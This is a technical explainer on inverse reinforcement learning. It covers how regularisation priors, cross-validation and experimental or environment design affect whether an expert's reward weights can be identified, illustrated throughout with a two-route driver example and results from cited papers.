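A Bayesian analysis makes the assumption explicit. Suppose that before seeing any choices, the analyst believes each weight comes independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v. The logarithm of this prior is −|w|²/(2v) plus a constant. When the fitting loss matches maximum likelihood, the log-likelihood of n demonstrations is −nL̂(w)/β. The most probable weights maximise the sum of the two, so they minimise

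L̂(w) + (β/(2nv))|w|².

This is the ridge loss with k = β/(nv). With k = 0.01, 1,000 choices and a temperature of 1, v is 0.1 and the prior standard deviation is 0.32. The weights (0.3, 0.1) are both within one standard deviation of zero. The weights (1.3, −0.9) are about four and three standard deviations from zero, so an analyst with this prior would have considered a driver with those weights almost impossible.

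The table shows the total squared error for other penalties:

| k | Prior standard deviation | Error if the weights are (0.3, 0.1) | Error if the weights are (1.3, −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.0004 | 1.58 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 1.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 2.20 |

A very light penalty improves the estimates a little for both drivers. Any penalty strong enough to improve them a lot for the original driver makes them much worse for the other one.

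The formula also shows that k should shrink as demonstrations accumulate. An analyst who keeps k at 0.01 with 100,000 choices implicitly uses a prior standard deviation of 0.03. The estimates would have almost no variance, but they would still average (0.42, −0.02) for the driver who likes distance.

### Choosing k by cross-validation

Most analysts choose k by *cross-validation*. They fit the weights on part of the data with several values of k and keep the value that best predicts the rest. Le Cessie and van Houwelingen (1992), in *Ridge Estimators in Logistic Regression*, considered three measures of prediction error for choosing k: the share of wrong classifications, the squared error and the negative log-likelihood. All three measure how well the model predicts behaviour, and those predictions barely change when the weights move in a weak direction.

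Suppose an analyst compares no penalty with k = 0.01 on 1,000 further choices by the driver who likes distance. The penalised weights have four times the squared error, but they reduce the total log-likelihood of the new choices by only 1.4 on average, which is less than the chance variation in that difference. In about a quarter of cases, the penalised weights would have the higher log-likelihood.

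A larger test set would reduce this noise, but even with unlimited test data, cross-validation can choose a k that gives poor estimates of the weights. Suppose the analyst adds 18 features that the driver ignores, unrelated to each other and to the savings, and again measures each in standard deviations. Shrinking their weights improves predictions, so the k that predicts best is about 0.21. Compared with no penalty, this k reduces the average KL divergence from 0.010 to 0.0076 but raises the total squared error in the weights from 0.47 to 2.4. The driver's weights of (1.3, −0.9) are estimated as about (0.15, 0.13). The k that minimizes the error in the weights is about 0.0004.

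*To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) shows that cross-validation can also be unstable in small data sets. Its example has 100 people and a single yes-or-no predictor. None of the 20 people without the predictor had the outcome. Cross-validation chose the smallest penalty available, and the coefficient grew towards infinity. When the researchers changed the data so that one of the 20 had the outcome, cross-validation chose the largest penalty and the coefficient was 0.06. With a fixed penalty, the coefficient was 1.54 in the original data and 0.65 in the changed data.

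Šinkovec and colleagues then simulated 72 scenarios with 1,000 data sets each. They compared the penalties chosen by tuning with two ideal penalties, one for estimating a coefficient and one for predicting probabilities, because the same penalty need not be best for both. In small or sparse data, the tuned penalties varied widely and were negatively correlated with the ideal ones, so tuning tended to shrink least when shrinkage would have helped most.

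In larger problems, the chosen penalty can be systematically too large. *Fast cross-validation for multi-penalty ridge regression* (2020) reports simulations with about 30,000 coefficients in which the penalty chosen by cross-validation was typically 12 to 16 times the true one. The penalty chosen by marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over the prior, was typically 26 to 42 times the true one. The paper treats accurate coefficients as too ambitious a goal under severe collinearity and aims for an accurate ranking instead. For the two-route driver, even the ranking of time and distance is little better than a guess.

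### Choosing k from prior knowledge

Hoerl and Kennard preferred a *ridge trace*, a plot of the estimates against k. They advised choosing a k at which the estimates are stable, have reasonable sizes and no longer have signs that appear wrong. The choice therefore depends on the analyst's unstated expectations. For the driver who likes distance, the estimates average (0.31, 0.07) at k = 0.02. An analyst who expects people to dislike long drives would see the negative sign disappear and accept weights almost identical to those of the original driver.

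Setting the prior directly is more transparent. Šinkovec and colleagues use a method in which the analyst states a plausible range for each feature's effect on the odds. Suppose the analyst is 95% sure that saving one standard deviation of time multiplies the odds of taking route A by something between 1/4 and 4. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by 1.96 gives a prior standard deviation of 0.71. With 1,000 choices, k is 0.002.

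Fixed penalties of this kind gave accurate coefficients and predictions in the simulations by Šinkovec and colleagues. However, the prior suited those simulations, in which the strongest yes-or-no predictor had a true coefficient of at most 0.83 per standard deviation, close to the prior's 0.71. Columbia Public Health's *Ridge Regression* notes that there is no consensus on how best to estimate the ideal k. An analyst who wants to interpret the weights should at least refit with several values of k. For the original driver, raising k from zero to 0.01 changes the average estimate of the sum from 0.40 to 0.39 and of the difference from 0.20 to 0.04.

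### Lasso and elastic net

The *lasso* penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, and the *elastic net* adds the two penalties. *Ridge, lasso, and elastic-net estimations of the modified Poisson and least-squares regressions* (2024) explains that both methods can select features as well as shrink their weights, because the absolute-value term sets some weights to exactly zero. Using either one means assuming that the expert ignores many of the features.

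The lasso handles near-collinear features poorly. When both weights are positive, the sum of their absolute values depends only on their total, so the penalty doesn't affect how the total is divided. It affects the division only when one weight would otherwise be negative, and then it usually sets that weight to zero. In the two-route example at a correlation of 0.99, a light lasso penalty (0.002 times the sum of absolute weights) would drop distance in roughly 40% of samples and time in roughly 25%. In those samples, the analyst would see a driver who cares about only one feature, and which one would depend on chance. Adding a ridge term makes the fit more likely to keep both features, because for a given total the ridge penalty is smallest when the weights are equal.

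Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, used an elastic net to learn cost weights for robot motion. Their algorithm learns from a single demonstration. In each round it computes the best trajectory under the current weights, compares its features with those of the demonstration and adjusts the weights. It accepts the adjustment only if the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or in cost. The elastic net penalises the change in the weights in each round, so it favours changing a few weights at a time and pulls them towards their previous values rather than towards zero.

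The first tests used a point mass that had to reach a goal and avoid obstacles. One cost increased with distance from the goal, while another increased with the size of the state and so pulled the mass back towards its start. A competing method without the elastic net penalty could not balance these two costs and failed to avoid the obstacles. Mehrdad and colleagues also removed parts of their own algorithm in an environment with four obstacles. The algorithm failed completely when they removed the penalty, the test for accepting steps and the use of shortened trajectories as extra data all at once. With shortened trajectories alone, some runs reached the goal. Adding either the penalty or the acceptance test improved the results, but several runs still hit obstacles, and the full algorithm did best.

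The penalty therefore helped the search find weights that produce good behaviour. Mehrdad and colleagues judged the trajectories but did not compare the weights, so it is unknown whether the penalty brought the weights closer to the true ones. For a simulated arm with seven joints and 37 features, they replaced the penalty with limits of 0 and 1 on each weight. On the original task, the cost of the learned behaviour under the true weights was 14% above the minimum. After the experimenters moved the obstacles and the goal, it was twice the minimum, although the learned behaviour avoided obstacles that the trajectory with the lowest true cost ran into.

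### Sparsity and rank priors

When rewards change over time, an analyst can assume that the changes follow a simple pattern. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies two such assumptions. Under the sparsity prior, the reward switches only a few times and is constant in between. The paper's algorithm works backwards from the last step, extends each stretch for as long as one reward can explain the policy, and provably finds the smallest number of switches. Under the rank prior, the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features, which the analyst does not know in advance. The method for this case uses a convex approximation to look for a low-rank table of rewards.

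These priors select a simple reward from the many that explain the behaviour equally well, but they need an accurate estimate of that behaviour. In a grid of 25 cells with 50 time steps and five switches, the sparsity method found all the switches when it had the exact policy or eight million trajectories. With 200,000 trajectories, it found 1.1 switches on average, so like other shrinkage, it produced a simpler reward when data were scarce. The method needed so many trajectories because it estimated the action probabilities separately for every cell and time step.

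Shehab and colleagues also tested whether rewards found with the rank prior transfer to grids with barriers or sticky cells. With barriers, the average log-likelihood of new trajectories was −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for a method that assumed a constant reward. The learner had the exact policy in this test, so the result concerns ambiguity between rewards, not sampling error. Neither prior would separate time from distance for the two-route driver, whose weights are constant and whose features the analyst already knows.

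### Shrinkage towards related tasks

If the analyst has demonstrations from several people or for several tasks, the penalty can pull each set of weights towards their common mean instead of towards zero. Gleave and Habryka (2018) added this penalty to the IRL loss in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the mean, which they estimated from the current weights of all the tasks.

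They tested it in a 9 × 9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver, with three reward functions that differed only in the values of gold and silver. The algorithm received 1,000 trajectories for each of two functions and between 1 and 100 for the third, and had to learn a separate reward for each cell. It found a near-optimal policy after two trajectories from the third task in all five runs, while IRL on that task alone needed at least 50 in its best run. Of three penalty strengths, the middle one worked best with few trajectories, and all three reached near-optimal performance by about 20.

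Unlike the other penalties in this section, this one adds information, because it uses other demonstrations. In the two-route example, 50 similar drivers with 1,000 choices each would reduce the standard error of the average difference between the weights from 0.89 to 0.13, even if they all faced a correlation of 0.99. But the penalty also makes an unusual driver look ordinary. With k = 0.01, it would remove 80% of any departure from the group in the weak direction. The remaining individual differences would be little evidence of which drivers really are different.

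### Dropping and merging features

An analyst can also remove a weak direction by changing the list of features. Dropping distance amounts to assuming that its weight is zero. Merging the two savings into a single feature, their sum in standard deviations, assumes that their weights are equal. The total squared errors are similar to those of the ridge penalty:

| Method | Assumption | Error if the weights are (0.3, 0.1) | Error if the weights are (1.3, −0.9) |
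|---|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ridge, k = 0.01 | both weights are small | 0.03 | 1.57 |
| Drop distance | distance has no weight | 0.02 | 1.61 |
| Merge | the weights are equal | 0.02 | 2.42 |

Merging time and distance into one feature gives a weight that is easy to report correctly. The analyst can call it "the value of a route that is both quicker and shorter", which the choices determine, and make no claim about either feature alone. A ridge fit gives separate weights for time and distance, and a reader may not realise that the penalty largely determined the split between them.

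In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) choose reward features from all the squares and products of the state variables. They estimate the probability of each recorded trajectory from the density of the states it visits, then keep the features that individually best predict this probability. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, policies trained with the selected features scored 455 out of 500, compared with 115 for all features and 93 for a hand-picked list. On two other tasks, the selected features did about as well as the full set.

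Feature selection simplified the reward without harming behaviour on the training task. But a test that scores features one at a time gives two near-collinear features nearly the same score, so it may well keep both. Baimukashev and colleagues compared policies, not weights, so their results do not show whether the selected features were the ones the expert valued.

### False certainty and the full posterior

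One objection to all these methods is that they make the weights look more certain than they are, and this is true of ridge estimates with ordinary standard errors. At k = 0.01, the standard error of each weight in the two-route example falls from 0.45 to 0.095. For the driver who likes distance, a typical 95% interval for the time weight would be 0.42 ± 0.19, which excludes the true value of 1.3. The interval is narrow because a strong penalty makes the estimate vary little between samples, but the estimates are centered on the wrong value.

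The problem is worst in the weakest directions, because the sampling variance h/(n(h + k)²) is largest when h equals k and falls to zero as h approaches zero. For example, if no route has a toll, the ridge estimate of the toll weight is zero in every sample, so its standard error is also zero.

The Bayesian version avoids this by keeping the whole *posterior*, the distribution of weights that remain plausible given the prior and the choices. Near its peak, the posterior is approximately normal with covariance β(H + kI)⁻¹/n. The variance along an eigenvector with curvature h is β/(n(h + k)), which increases as h falls and equals the prior variance when h is zero. At k = 0.01, the analyst would report the toll weight as 0 ± 0.62, the same as the prior.

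For the time weight, the posterior standard deviation at k = 0.01 is 0.20, about twice the sampling standard error. The interval of 0.42 ± 0.40 still excludes the true value of 1.3, because the prior gives such a driver almost no probability. With the wider prior of 0.71, the interval for the same driver averages 0.81 ± 0.66 and includes 1.3. A posterior is therefore trustworthy only if its prior is, but readers can inspect the prior.

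Gleave and Habryka noted in 2018 that existing Bayesian IRL methods could not handle complex environments with continuous states. For a reward with a few dozen weights, the normal approximation needs only H and one matrix inversion, though it works poorly when the data are separated. The analyst can also report h/(h + k) for each eigenvector, the share of the estimate that comes from the demonstrations.

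## Choosing demonstrations that separate the features

A penalty makes up for missing information with an assumption. If the analyst can influence which choices the expert faces, it is often possible to collect the information instead. Demonstrations from different settings are independent, so their log-likelihoods add up, and so do their curvature matrices. With n₁ demonstrations from a setting with curvature matrix H₁, n₂ from a setting with H₂ and so on, the total information is

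n₁H₁ + n₂H₂ + …

If the expert has the same weights and a temperature of 1 in every setting, the covariance of the maximum-likelihood weights is approximately the inverse of this sum.

After the driver's 1,000 choices at a correlation of 0.99, the total information is 497.5 in the direction that raises both weights and 2.5 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. In a city where the savings in time and distance are uncorrelated, each choice adds 0.25 in each direction. Fifty choices there raise the total in the second direction from 2.5 to 15, which reduces the variance in that direction to a sixth. A choice in the original city adds only 0.0025 in that direction, so the same improvement would take 5,000 more choices there.

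The standard error of each weight falls from 0.45 to 0.19, and the chance that one of them has the wrong sign falls from about two-thirds to about a third. A one-third chance is still too high for most purposes, but the extra choices make up less than 5% of the data.

The second setting can help even if it would be poor by itself. In a city with a correlation of −0.99, the quicker route is nearly always the longer one. Choices there give a lot of information about the difference between the weights but almost none about their sum. An analyst who splits the demonstrations equally between this city and the old one gets an average information of 0.25 per choice in both directions, the same as if the savings were uncorrelated.

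### Which choices are informative

Choices are most useful when they involve a large trade-off and the expert finds the options about equally good. Suppose the analyst may offer any pair of routes that differ by up to 5 standard deviations. The original driver's weights are 0.3 per standard deviation of time (1.5 minutes) and 0.1 per standard deviation of distance (1 km). That driver is indifferent between two routes if one is 2.4 minutes faster (1.58 standard deviations) but 4.7 km longer (4.74 standard deviations). This single choice adds 5.0 to the information in the weak direction, the same amount as 2,000 choices in the old city.

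The analyst needs to know the weights roughly to find such a pair. The driver who likes distance, with weights (1.3, −0.9), would take the quicker and longer route 99.8% of the time, so the same choice adds only 0.036 for that driver. One or two answers would help tell the two drivers apart, but more would add little.

Statisticians who design surveys and experiments have the same difficulty. *D-optimal Designs for Multinomial Logistic Models* (2017) notes that the information matrix depends on the unknown parameters in every such model except linear ones. It averages the matrix over a prior distribution on them and designs the experiment for that average. It also shows that spreading observations evenly, a common practice, may be inefficient.

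*Optimal experimental design* is the branch of statistics that chooses observations to make estimates precise. A *D-optimal* design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues. For two weights, the area of the 95% confidence region is inversely proportional to the square root of this determinant. Fifty more choices in the old city would shrink that area by 5%, while fifty in the city with unrelated savings would shrink it by 60%. D-optimality is the criterion researchers use most often for choice experiments, according to *Constructing Bayesian Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments by Simulated Annealing* (2024).

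A *G-optimal* design minimises the largest variance of any prediction the analyst may need to make. After the 1,000 choices in the old city, the predicted difference in reward has about 200 times as much variance when a route saves a standard deviation of time but adds one of distance than when it saves both. A G-optimal design therefore needs data on pairs in which the faster route is longer. In linear regression, G-optimality and D-optimality lead to the same design if the analyst can divide the budget in any proportion, by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz equivalence theorem.

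In a longer task, the analyst can sometimes ask what the expert would do in one particular state. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects states for such queries. It proves that if the learner's policy has a significant chance of being badly wrong in some state, observing the expert there yields a guaranteed minimum amount of information.

Such questions are limited to situations that occur in the environment. In the old city, the 5% of days with the largest gap between the two savings are about 5.6 times as informative in the weak direction as an average day, while a day in the city with unrelated savings is 100 times as informative. If two features are strongly correlated throughout the environment, the analyst has to change the environment to separate them.

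### Choosing environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed letting the learner choose the environments. They assumed an exactly optimal expert, so the policy observed in each environment adds linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy. They proved that a learner who can set the dynamics freely needs only a logarithmic number of environments to recover the reward up to its scale and an added constant. If the learner has to pick from a fixed list, choosing the most informative environment each time is within logarithmic factors of the best possible selection. These results concern identifiability, and the main setting assumes the learner sees the expert's whole policy.

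*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) selects environments where uncertainty about the reward could most reduce performance. The method samples rewards that are plausible given the demonstrations so far. For each candidate environment, it finds the policy that does best on average over the sample and calculates how much reward that policy loses compared with the best policy for each sampled reward. The expert then demonstrates in the environment with the largest average loss. This avoids using demonstrations to learn parts of the reward that would not affect behaviour in any environment.

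One example is a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, in which the learner can move the obstacles. After three mazes with two demonstrations each, the learner had located all three goals and the lava. With a fixed maze, it found only the nearest goal because the expert never went to the others. It also failed to find all the goals when the mazes were randomly generated.

Their larger tests used four simulated control tasks, with 50 demonstrations in up to ten environments. They scored the learned rewards on ten new environments per task, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert:

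| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments helped in most of these tasks. The evidence that the choice of environments matters is weaker, because none of the four differences between chosen and random environments exceeds about 1.5 standard errors.

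### Selection by information gain

Villin and colleagues choose environments by their curvature matrices, which leads to a guarantee on the number of demonstrations. After a warm-up that rotates through the available environments, each round has three steps:

- For every available environment, calculate the curvature matrix at the current estimate of the weights.
- Request demonstrations in the environment that would add the most to the information collected so far.
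- Refit the weights to all the demonstrations.

Their experiments measure the gain by the increase in the determinant's logarithm, so the rule builds a D-optimal design one step at a time. After the driver's 1,000 choices, one more in the old city would add 0.002 to the logarithm, and one in the city with unrelated savings would add 0.096. The main version of the theory instead measures the gain by the ratio g from the transfer bound, which is closer to G-optimality.

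The proof bounds how much information remains to be gained. Each round raises the log-determinant by the score of the chosen environment. The determinant grows at most polynomially with the number of rounds, so the scores over k rounds add up to at most about d log k, where d is the number of identifiable directions. The algorithm always chooses an environment with nearly the highest score, and an environment's score only falls as information accumulates, so after k rounds no environment can score much above (d log k)/k.

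Combined with the transfer bound, this limits the loss in every available environment to the order of

d* × d/(number of demonstrations),

up to logarithmic factors, where d* is the effective dimension. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but does not appear in this rate. For pure rotation, the analysis guarantees only a rate with the number of environments in place of d, because most demonstrations could come from environments with nothing new to offer. With 100 candidate cities and a driver who has two weights, that is a factor of 50.

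The warm-up the theorem requires is far too long to use. With the experiments' 100-step trajectories and temperature of 0.05, meeting the condition for ending the warm-up would take more than a billion demonstrations. Villin and colleagues call the bound conservative and set the warm-up to a third of the budget, or about 33 demonstrations out of 100. The theorem therefore does not cover their experiments, so the results are separate evidence.

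### Tests on random environments and mazes

The earlier comparison between one environment and rotation comes from a larger set of tests, in which Villin and colleagues used two kinds of training set, each with ten random environments, and 20 random seeds. In the "uniformly diverse" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments had much in common and others were isolated. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations:

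| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Information gain after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Environment design (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Rotation | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, selection by information gain visited the environments about equally often, so it did little better than rotation. In the other sets, it concentrated on the most isolated environment and on those that shared the most with the rest. This reduced the loss by about a third on unseen environments and about two-thirds on the ten training environments, compared with rotation. The reduction was smaller on unseen environments because their loss depends partly on directions that none of the ten reveal,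 whatever the order of selection. The set of available environments also matters a great deal, since rotating through a uniformly diverse set gave a much lower loss than selecting by information gain within an arbitrarily diverse one.

The second experiment used sets of 100 mazes, each on a grid of 49 cells. The expert earned a reward by waiting in any of three goal cells, and the mazes ranged from almost empty to impossible. Choosing mazes by information gain from the start achieved the same loss with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100, one per maze. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Information gain also did better than rotation in sets of five and 20 mazes.

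The warm-up made results worse in both experiments. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, using a third of the budget for the warm-up raised the loss on the training environments by about 15%. Villin and colleagues suggest that the selection rule does not need a warm-up because it already begins with environments that reveal something new. But all these tests used an expert that followed the assumed model exactly, and a warm-up may be more useful when the early estimates are less reliable.

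They also tested choosing the whole sequence in advance, calculating the curvature as if all the weights were zero. This requires no answers from the expert. It worked nearly as well as step-by-step selection on the random environments, but worse than rotation on the mazes. An expert with zero weights would move at random, whereas the real one walks to a goal and stays there, so the calculated curvature can be badly wrong. For the two-route driver, who rarely has a strong preference between the routes, choosing in advance would be almost as good as choosing step by step.

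### Why an impossible maze can be informative

The selection rule often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that such mazes "yield no information at all". Villin and colleagues explain that if the goals are blocked but the rest of the maze is open, a soft-optimal expert moves at random, which reveals that all the cells it can reach are equally rewarding.

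Choices between equally good options are the most informative, as in the two-route example. In an open maze without a goal, the expert makes 100 such choices all over the grid. In a solvable maze, it walks to a goal and spends most of the trajectory there, almost certain to wait at each step, which reveals a lot about the goal but little about the other cells. A maze without a goal would still be nearly useless if it confined the expert to a few cells.

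The argument depends on the expert model. A person who sees that every goal is out of reach may stand still or give up, and the learner would then infer that the person likes that cell. Before using impossible tasks with people, an analyst should check how they behave when nothing is at stake.

### Moving the object instead of the robot

A person can also change the environment in the middle of a task. If a robot arm passes over a laptop, the person can drag the arm away, but this also moves it away from anything next to the laptop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person move the laptop instead, while the robot repeats the same motion. All features of the motion stay constant, so only the laptop's position can explain why the scene has become acceptable.

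In the main test, a cup stood beside the laptop, and only the laptop mattered. Each correction was a short sequence leading from a bad configuration to a good one. When the corrections moved the arm, all four models assigned a high cost to the area where the laptop and cup had originally been, and none learned to avoid the laptop itself. When the corrections moved the laptop, a model whose inputs describe the arm's position relative to each object learned a cost close to the true one.

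The other three models did worse with the same edits. Two spread the cost over too wide an area, and the third, an earlier method with too little information about the scene, could not connect the cost to the laptop. An edit can separate two features only if the model represents them separately. In a simpler test without the cup, all four models learned the cost from corrections to the arm, so edits are most useful when objects are close together.

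Ngui and colleagues generated the corrections themselves, repeating each test with five random seeds, and have not yet studied how people would use the method. They learned the shape of a cost but not its weight relative to other costs. To learn the weight, they suggest asking people to move the object only until the motion becomes acceptable. This would locate the point of indifference, where a choice between two routes is also most informative.

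### A teacher who knows the weights

In *machine teaching*, the reverse problem, a teacher who already knows the reward selects the examples from which a learner will infer it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several environments and four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. If the teacher is perfectly rational, each piece of feedback implies one or more constraints of the form w·x ≥ 0, where w is the vector of reward weights and x is a difference in features.

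They prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can fail to rule out wrong reward weights. If a second environment has a feature difference that is not a combination of those available in the first, some wrong weight vector satisfies every constraint from the first environment but violates one from the second. Their algorithm lists all the constraints that any feedback in any training environment could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that covers the most remaining constraints, then picks feedback within the chosen environments in the same way.

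They tested it on two kinds of grid, one of them with lava, using ten random seeds and 50 layouts of each kind, and held out ten of the 50. Policies based on the learned rewards had no loss on the held-out layouts of the plain grid and almost none on those with lava. Policies learned from the same amount of feedback, drawn at random across environments, had a substantial loss. With demonstrations on the plain grid, the algorithm used 4.3 environments on average and random selection used 5.2. Since the algorithm used slightly fewer environments, its advantage must come mostly from which environments and examples it picked.

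Lava had the largest of the four weights, but random comparisons did poorly in the lava grids because two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch. Emergency stops did better because the teacher tends to stop the agent just before it enters the lava.

Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work. It would change the problem considerably, because their algorithm treats a constraint as settled after one example. In the original two-route table, the driver takes the better route only 57% of the time, so a single choice would imply the wrong constraint 43% of the time. With noisy feedback, the teacher also has to decide how often to repeat each example, and the information matrix measures how much information those repetitions provide.

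### Conditions and costs

Adding up information from several environments assumes that the expert's temperature is the same in all of them. Villin and colleagues also assume that the learner knows this temperature. Misjudging it by the same factor in every environment rescales all the weights and adds a loss that does not shrink with more demonstrations. For small errors, this loss grows only with the square of the error.

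A temperature that differs between environments can distort the estimated ratios between weights. Suppose the driver chooses more randomly in the unfamiliar city, at a temperature of 2, but the analyst assumes it is 1 in both cities. The 50 choices in the unfamiliar city mostly determine the estimated difference between the weights, while the 1,000 choices in the old city mostly determine the estimated sum. The estimates centre on about (0.26, 0.14), so time appears 1.8 times as important as distance when it is three times as important. An analyst with enough choices from each city can check for this by estimating a separate temperature for each.

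Computation also limits these methods. Kleine Buening and colleagues report that the number of policies their method for large environments has to optimise grows with the square of the number of rounds. Villin and colleagues' method reuses policies it has already calculated to choose environments, but every step of the fit needs a new policy for each environment used so far. With 100 mazes, 100 rounds and 100 steps per fit, the method can need half a million policies. Each takes a fraction of a second to calculate in a maze of 49 cells, but would take far longer in a physical simulation. Villin and colleagues have tested their method only on small environments with finitely many states, and suggest neural networks for larger ones.

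Adding environments cannot identify every weight. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts in different environments is enough to identify an unrestricted reward if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. The weather on the driver's route is an example. The resulting ambiguity does not make predictions less accurate unless the agent later gains some control over that part of the state.

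An analyst working with recorded human behaviour usually cannot choose the environment, but may still be able to choose which records to collect. Roadworks, a new toll or a closed bridge can separate time from distance for a few weeks, and 50 trips from such a period may be as informative as thousands of ordinary ones. The analyst can calculate their curvature from the available routes before paying for the data. Selecting days by the available routes does not bias the estimates, but selecting them by the route the driver took does. A sample of days on which the driver chose the longer route would make almost any driver appear to prefer longer routes.
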